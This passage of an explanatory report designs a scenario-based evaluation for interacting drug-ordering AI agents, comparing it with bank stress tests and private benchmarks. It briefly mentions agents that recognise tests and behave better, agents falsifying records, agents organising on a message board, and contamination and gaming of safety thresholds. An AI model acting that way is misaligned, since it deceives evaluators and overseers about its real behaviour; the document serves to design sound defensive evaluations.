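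Evaluators have had very different levels of access. Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on security repairs, which requires only the ability to use the model. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read some of the model's reasoning and gave it information about the model's development, but required approval of METR's report before publication. In 2026, AISI tested several models before their release. METR had more access when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, because its staff could read the agents' records inside OpenAI.

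In these cases, the developer agreed to give the evaluators special access, whereas the Federal Reserve doesn't depend on a bank's goodwill for its loan data. An evaluator who needs an invitation to the next test may hesitate to publish a harsh report on this one, even if nobody asks for changes to the report.

With enough access, though, an AI evaluator can check a developer's results more directly than the ECB can check a bank's. It can rerun the same test, and it can swap old and new versions the way Niepmann and Stebunovs did, without having to estimate anything. Imagine that the developer of the hospital agents reports a fall in shortages from 6% of runs to 2%. Between the two reports it has changed both the agents and the simulated wholesaler. An outside evaluator runs all four combinations:

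| | Old wholesaler program | New wholesaler program |
|---|---|---|
| Old agents | 6% | 3% |
| New agents | 5% | 2% |

The new agents account for only one point of the four-point improvement, and the other three come from an easier test. The developer may have had a good reason to change the test program, if the old one rationed drugs in a way no real wholesaler would, but it should have to explain the change. This check works only if developers keep old agents and old test programs in working order.

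### When a score decides a release

An AI company's safety framework is a published policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards a model needs if it has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one. Typically the company writes the tests, runs them, chooses the threshold and decides what the result means, much as if a bank wrote its own buffer formula.

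In these tests, the developer benefits from a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to make little effort. If a model succeeds at a break-in task in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail. With 50 independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who stops after one failed attempt can truthfully report that the model failed, even though a determined attacker would make all 50.

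Sharp thresholds make this worse. Suppose a rule requires costly extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 20% of attempts. If a model's true rate is 21% and the developer makes 200 attempts, the model has about a one in three chance of scoring below 20% by luck. If the developer can run the test three times and report only the lowest score, the chance rises to 70%. An outside evaluator can prevent this selective reporting by fixing the number of attempts in advance and counting them all.

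A company also has less reason to resist a cautious reading of its test results when the consequences are milder. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against its use in making weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring them, but it could no longer rule this out. The cautious reading meant some extra work for Anthropic and inconvenience for users. If the same reading had blocked the release, the company would have had a much stronger reason to keep testing until the doubt went away.

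The banking evidence supports the concern that high stakes corrupt a test, and also the concern that people ignore a test without stakes. US banks bought macro hedges to improve their results on a test that had consequences, while Silicon Valley Bank's managers could respond to failing their own liquidity test by changing its assumptions. The ECB's cyber test probably worked better than a purely voluntary exercise would have, because a supervisor could follow up on its findings.

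This makes Barr's argument harder to apply to AI. He can propose taking the formula out of the stress test because the Federal Reserve could still order a bank to hold more capital. If an AI company replaces the threshold in its own framework with judgment, the party that wants to sell the model makes that judgment. While developers run the tests and decide on release themselves, a fixed threshold is safer, even though developers can game it, provided that outsiders choose some of the scenarios and count the attempts. An outside body with the power to delay a release could use the ECB's looser method, treating a score as the start of an inquiry and penalising a developer more for a careless or misleading test than for a bad result.

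## Designing a scenario-based test for interacting agents

Suppose that six developers want to sell drug-ordering agents to the eight hospitals. Before they switch any agent on, the hospitals pay an independent evaluator to test how the agents behave together. The evaluator takes seven steps:

1. Define the joint outcomes that count as failure.
2. Publish the rules, the scoring principles and some practice scenarios.
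3. Freeze the agents, then draw held-out scenarios from a generator.
4. Vary which agents meet.
5. Add scenarios found by reverse search.
6. Run the test.
7. Publish the used scenarios and replace them.

All prices and scores for this test are invented. Each agent costs 5 cents per simulated day, so a 30-day run with eight agents costs $12.

### Defining failure

The evaluator agrees on three limits with the hospitals. Patients at any one hospital must not miss more than 100 doses in a month if there is enough of the drug for everyone. The hospitals together must not let more than 5% of their doses expire. No agent may falsify records or contact anyone outside the simulation.

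If the evaluator counted only missed doses, a developer could pass by training its agents to overfill every shelf. The limit on expired doses guards against this. European banks did something similar before their stress tests, when they improved their capital ratios but let their liquidity fall.

This step takes a few days of pharmacists' time. It fails if the agents do harm in a way nobody listed, as OpenAI's agents did when they organised on a message board. People should therefore read a sample of the complete records, including those of runs that passed. If they find a new kind of harm, the hospitals should hear about it at once, and the evaluator can add it to the rules for the next round.

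### What developers see in advance

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into its content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) and its design (what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so). They recommend keeping the content private and publishing the design, much as the College Board does with the SAT, the US college admission test. The Board keeps live questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

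The evaluator can mostly follow this advice but should publish more of the scoring. Truong and colleagues would hide the scoring thresholds too, because developers can tune a model to a known rule. That concern justifies hiding an indirect check, such as a rule that flags any transfer above 200 doses, since an agent can send 199, but it is a weak reason to hide the limit on missed doses, which a developer can meet only by protecting patients. The US banks' complaint about fairness also applies, since the result determines whether a developer can sell its product.

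If the hospitals want a single overall score, the evaluator can announce that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, a method that Truong and colleagues take from economics. For example, missed doses might count for 80% and expired doses for 20%, or the other way round. A developer that neglects either problem then risks a poor score. In theory this can work better than publishing fixed weights if developers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the evaluator does.

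Developers also receive the simulated wholesaler and 200 practice scenarios. Building a realistic simulator takes months, but once it is public, developers can point out mistakes in it, as banks do with the Federal Reserve's models. The danger is that all six developers could tune their agents to the same 200 scenarios, which would make the agents more alike, as happened with the portfolios of large US banks.

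### Freezing the agents and drawing scenarios

Each developer hands over its final agents before the evaluator draws any held-out scenarios. The Federal Reserve applied the same principle in its 2025 proposal. It planned to keep disclosing the final scenarios only after banks' portfolios were fixed. It also planned to move the balance-sheet date from December 31 to September 30, about two weeks before the deadline for publishing draft scenarios. In late 2025, banks had almost ten weeks between the draft scenarios and the balance-sheet date, and the change would close that gap.

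The hospitals must use the same version that the evaluator tested. European banks reversed most of their improvement while the test was still under way, and a developer could likewise undo an improvement with a software update. The hospitals can require a new test after each major update, though this will delay real improvements.

The generator is a program that chooses the details of a scenario at random, such as how far deliveries fall, how much stock each hospital has and whether a false rumour spreads. It produced the practice scenarios and now produces 200 held-out ones, so the two sets differ in difficulty only by chance. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses this method for 41 families of electrical engineering tasks. Each family has a public case, and a generator with a private seed (the starting number for its random choices) supplies new ones.

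A generator can also produce 200 versions of essentially one scenario, just as the Federal Reserve's two recession scenarios in 2014 were nearly the same test. The evaluator therefore writes another 100 held-out scenarios of kinds that developers have not practised, such as a wholesaler that stops answering or a second drug that can replace the first. Each takes two hours of expert time, or 200 hours in total. These scenarios may be harder than the practice ones, so the evaluator leaves them out when comparing practice and held-out scores.

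### Mixing agents and adding known failures

The developer under test supplies four of the eight agents, and the other four come from its five rivals. This leaves 70 possible sets of partners, so the evaluator can use each set two or three times in 200 scenarios.

The Bank of England found that fund managers' plans for repo did not match banks' plans, which is a reason to take the extra trouble. AI research also offers some direct evidence. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a contest that put agents in new social situations with unfamiliar partners whose interests partly conflicted with theirs. Few agents did well across very different situations. Those that did better tended to be adaptable, persuasive and respectful of norms. Persuasiveness could be harmful in a drug shortage if it helps one agent talk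 the others out of their doses.

Mixed groups make it harder to assign blame. When a group fails, the evaluator can replace the developer's four agents with a simple rule, "order what the hospital used yesterday", and run the scenario again. If the shortage disappears, those agents probably helped cause it. But if all eight agents double their orders, the shortage may remain whichever four the evaluator replaces, and no developer would seem responsible. The evaluator should therefore count failures by the whole group and use the replacement runs only to help explain them. Mixed groups also require six competitors to make their agents available in the same week.

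The evaluator then adds scenarios found by a reverse search. Two examples from banking support this step. The official scenarios would probably have missed Silicon Valley Bank's weakness, and banks devised a wide range of crises for the ECB. A search of 3,000 runs costs $36,000. The evaluator should search with the previous round's agents, so that no developer faces scenarios built against its own current product. The drawback is that the search may find weaknesses that newer agents no longer have.

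Scenarios that the evaluator chose because they cause failures need a separate score. Including them in the pass rate would make failures look more common than they are.

### Running the test and replacing the scenarios

For each developer, the evaluator runs the 200 practice and 300 held-out scenarios once each, in random order and with the same settings. The 500 runs cost $6,000. The evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance and does the scoring itself, because European banks that projected their own losses seem to have tailored their models to each test. This step fails if the agents recognise the test and behave better because of it.

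Developers that run the models on their own servers will still receive the held-out scenarios during the test. A presentation at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, argues that private and continuously refreshed benchmarks make contamination impossible by design, but this is true only if no developer ever receives the questions. The company behind *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of office tasks for agents, runs its 181 private tasks on its own computers and does not send them to free hosted services. The company describes this as a practice, not a technical guarantee. A strict rule against sending questions to developers would exclude every model that the evaluator can't run itself.

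Using each scenario only once is simpler. A developer gains little by keeping a scenario that the evaluator will soon publish anyway, as long as all six developers take the test within a few days of one another.

After each round, the used scenarios become practice material and the evaluator draws new ones. Otherwise the test would become outdated, as OFHEO's did. The generator supplies replacements with almost no extra work, but experts have to write another 100 unfamiliar scenarios. To keep the rounds comparable, the evaluator can run last round's agents on the new scenarios. If they passed 85% of the old held-out set and pass only 80% of the new one, the new set is probably harder.

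After several rounds, developers may have enough examples to reconstruct the generator, just as banks can roughly infer the supervisory equations from their yearly results. The unfamiliar scenarios are the main protection against this.

Developers also need notice when the evaluator changes the simulator or the scoring. The Federal Reserve proposed to seek public comment on any model change that would move one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or move the banks' ratios by at least 0.1 points on average. Because it would assess each change separately, five changes that each lowered a bank's ratio by 0.15 points could lower it by 0.75 points without public comment, if each moved the banks' ratios by less than 0.1 points on average. The evaluator can avoid this problem by running old agents with all the changes in place and announcing the total effect.

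### The disclosure schedule

| Time | What developers receive | What the public receives | What only the evaluator and an auditor see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks before the test | Rules, limits, simulator, practice scenarios | The same | Generator and indirect checks |
| 2 weeks before | Nothing new; they hand over their final agents | A digital fingerprint of the generator and scorer | Held-out scenarios |
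| Test week | The text that reaches their servers | Nothing | Records of all runs |
| 2 weeks after | Their own scores, failures by type, and records of their practice runs | Nothing | Records of held-out runs |
| 6 weeks after | All scores, once appeals have ended | The same | Records of held-out runs |
| 12 weeks after | Used scenarios, records and scorer | The same | Generator, until the evaluator retires it |

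A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so outsiders can later confirm that the evaluator used the generator and scorer it had prepared before the test.

### Reading a gap between practice and held-out scores

Suppose one developer's agents pass 190 of the 200 practice scenarios (95%) and 170 of the 200 held-out scenarios from the same generator (85%). The gap is 10 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

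0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 200 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) = 0.10 ± 0.058

or about 4 to 16 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The gap indicates gaming only if the two sets are equally hard. Drawing both from one generator ensures this, apart from chance differences that the interval already covers. If different people had written the two sets, the evaluator would need to measure the difference in difficulty using reference agents whose developers had seen neither set. If these agents passed 92% of the practice scenarios and 88% of the held-out ones, 4 of the 10 points would probably come from difficulty. The other 6 points would have an interval of roughly −2 to 14, which includes zero, so the evidence of gaming would no longer be clear.

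The gap would be the same whether the developer deliberately trained its agents on the answers or just tuned them for too long on the same 200 scenarios. The hospitals don't need to know which happened, because in either case the 85% is the better guide to how the agents will handle an unfamiliar shortage.

A small gap is weak evidence of honesty, because agents that recognise both sets as tests may behave well in both, and a developer that has reconstructed the generator will do well on both. Small gaps are also hard to detect. The evaluator would need nearly 700 scenarios of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 85%.

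### What private benchmarks have found

Recent AI benchmarks report gaps between public and held-out scores that range from large to none. *CAE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to write software for engineering simulations, and every model scored lower on its held-out cases than on its public ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.2 on the public cases and 42.0 on the held-out ones. On 22 tasks it got full marks on every public case but averaged 67 on the held-out ones. Part of the gap may arise because the held-out cases are harder, since the two sets differ in their physical inputs and coverage. Looking only at tasks with perfect public scores also exaggerates the drop, because some of those scores were lucky.

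*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing public items with unreleased items that match them in difficulty:

inflation gap = score on public items − score on matched private items

A 2024 study built a private version of a public question-answering benchmark and used four statistical checks to confirm that the two were alike. Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public one. This is better evidence of contamination than the gap in *CAE-Bench*, although it comes from older models answering questions, not from agents.

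In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, by contrast, all three agents did at least as well on fresh cases as on public ones. This is evidence against contamination, but the strongest agents scored so close to the maximum that there was little room for a gap between the two sets.

Differences in difficulty between public and private tasks can also hide gaming. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher pass rate on the full set of tasks than on the public tasks alone, because the private tasks included more easy ones. A developer could have trained on the public tasks without the model scoring visibly higher on them than on the private ones.

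Some benchmarks check their private items by correlating private scores with public ones, which is not enough. In *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of language models in Greek, the correlation was about 0.99, so the two sets rank models almost identically. But it would be just as high if every public score were 10 points too high. *Code4Scene* (2026), which tests agents that build 3D scenes, compared the scores themselves. Scores on its public set and full suite differed by 0.011 on average across ten configurations. Since 83 of the suite's 170 cases are public, the difference between public and private cases is probably about twice as large, which is still small.

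Estimates of leakage vary just as widely. *Why the Leaderboard Lies* (2026), a guide to reading benchmark scores, cites a study of six question-answering benchmarks in which between 1% and 45% of test questions had leaked into training data.

Keeping a large private test set takes a lot of work. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* describes a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with 25 public environments and 110 hidden ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each task in the previous version to check that humans could solve it. *Navital Gym* offers private evaluations as a paid service, which pays for such work but makes the evaluator depend on the companies it evaluates.

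### When no run fails

The hospitals accept some shortages in severe scenarios but no falsified records. Suppose no agent falsifies a record in any of the 300 held-out runs. If the true rate were 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no falsification would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

This calculation needs 300 independent runs. If the evaluator had run ten scenarios 30 times each, it would also have 300 runs, but they would be worth fewer:

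effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 runs give only as much information as about 44 independent ones, and the true failure rate could be as high as 6.6%. If whether an agent cheats depends only on the scenario, ρ is 1, the runs are equivalent to ten observations, and the rate could be as high as 26%. If no run fails, the evaluator can't estimate ρ, so the safe choice is to run 300 different scenarios once each and save repeats for investigating failures.

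Even then, the 1% figure applies only to the mix of scenarios the evaluator chose. If agents have an incentive to falsify records only in a price war, and no scenario includes one, the clean result provides no evidence about that risk.

### Contesting a result

A US bank has 15 days after receiving notice of its preliminary stress capital buffer to ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider it. The bank can also request an informal hearing, which the Board may grant if the two sides disagree about important facts. The Federal Reserve has generally told a bank no more about its own result than it tells the public, but the 2025 proposal discussed giving each bank extra detail.

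AI developers need a similar procedure, because some low scores come from the test's settings. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI objected to how the benchmark's official harness, the program that connects a model to the test, handled GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Noqta, a company blog, the model's official score was 7.8%. On the public environments, it scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI switched on two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

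OpenAI could make this argument without seeing any of the hidden environments. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from a second harness that preserves reasoning and condenses long conversations. Measuring how much these two settings would help on hidden environments takes another official run, because the public scores don't show it. ARC Prize also publishes recordings of models' attempts at public environments alongside their scores on hidden ones, as in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, so developers can study what went wrong.

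In the hospital test, a developer could likewise use its practice records to show that the harness cut off its agents' messages. The evaluator would then fix the harness and run the agents on new held-out scenarios.

If an error affects only a held-out scenario, the evaluator can ask the auditor to review the record, or give the developer the disputed scenario and replace it with a new one. A developer that could see every scenario it failed would learn a lot about the scenario generator, so the evaluator might let it see only ten.

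The evaluator should also reveal as little as possible about which answers would have passed. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that repeatedly improved a program for analysing Quran recitations. In the first study, the failure reports included the expected answers, which an agent could have memorised. For the second study, the researchers removed the answers from the reports, set aside about 40% of the data and scored the final programs on it themselves. A report to a developer can list "six failures after false rumours" without quoting the rumours.

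Appeals can also push scores up, because a developer will contest only the mistakes that hurt it. Barr similarly expects banks' comments to push capital requirements down. Suppose the scorer wrongly fails eight scenarios and wrongly passes eight others. If the developer wins all eight appeals, its 170 passes become 178, or 89%, although its agents are no better. To prevent this, the auditor should check a random sample of passes as carefully as it checks the contested failures.

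### Can outsiders trust a hidden test?

The obvious objection to this design is that outsiders can't check a hidden test for mistakes. FrontierMath, a research mathematics benchmark that AI companies cite when they announce models, keeps most of its problems private. In June 2026 its maintainer, Epoch AI, published a corrected version after its own audit found errors in 42% of the problems, according to *Why the Leaderboard Lies*. Outsiders might have found many of these errors sooner if more of the problems had been public.

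A hidden test also makes favouritism harder to detect. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboards, also sells training data to AI developers. If that data resembles the test, Scale AI's customers have an advantage that outsiders cannot measure.

An independent auditor would help with both problems. If 10 of the 200 held-out scenarios are faulty, an auditor who checks 40 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one. Truong and colleagues consider the US standards agency NIST a good example to follow. It tests face recognition software on secret images, has no commercial interest in the outcome, and publishes detailed results and methods. But the public still has to trust the auditor, which could leak scenarios or become too friendly with the developers it deals with every year.

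Delayed publication requires less trust. The evaluator can take the generator's seed from a public lottery drawn after the developers hand over their agents. The auditor can then confirm that the generator produces the 200 test scenarios from that seed, and anyone can repeat the check once the evaluator stops using the generator and publishes it. The evaluator therefore can't choose easy scenarios to suit one developer. The generator could still have favoured that developer's agents from the start, but outsiders would have a chance of noticing this when they read the published scenarios.

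The drawback of the schedule above is that outsiders cannot check the scenarios for mistakes until six weeks after the scores come out, and by then the hospitals may already have switched the agents on. During those six weeks, the hospitals could treat the scores as provisional and have a pharmacist approve every unusually large order. If outsiders find a serious mistake, the evaluator can correct the scores, and the hospitals can still change their decision before they rely on the agents in a real shortage.
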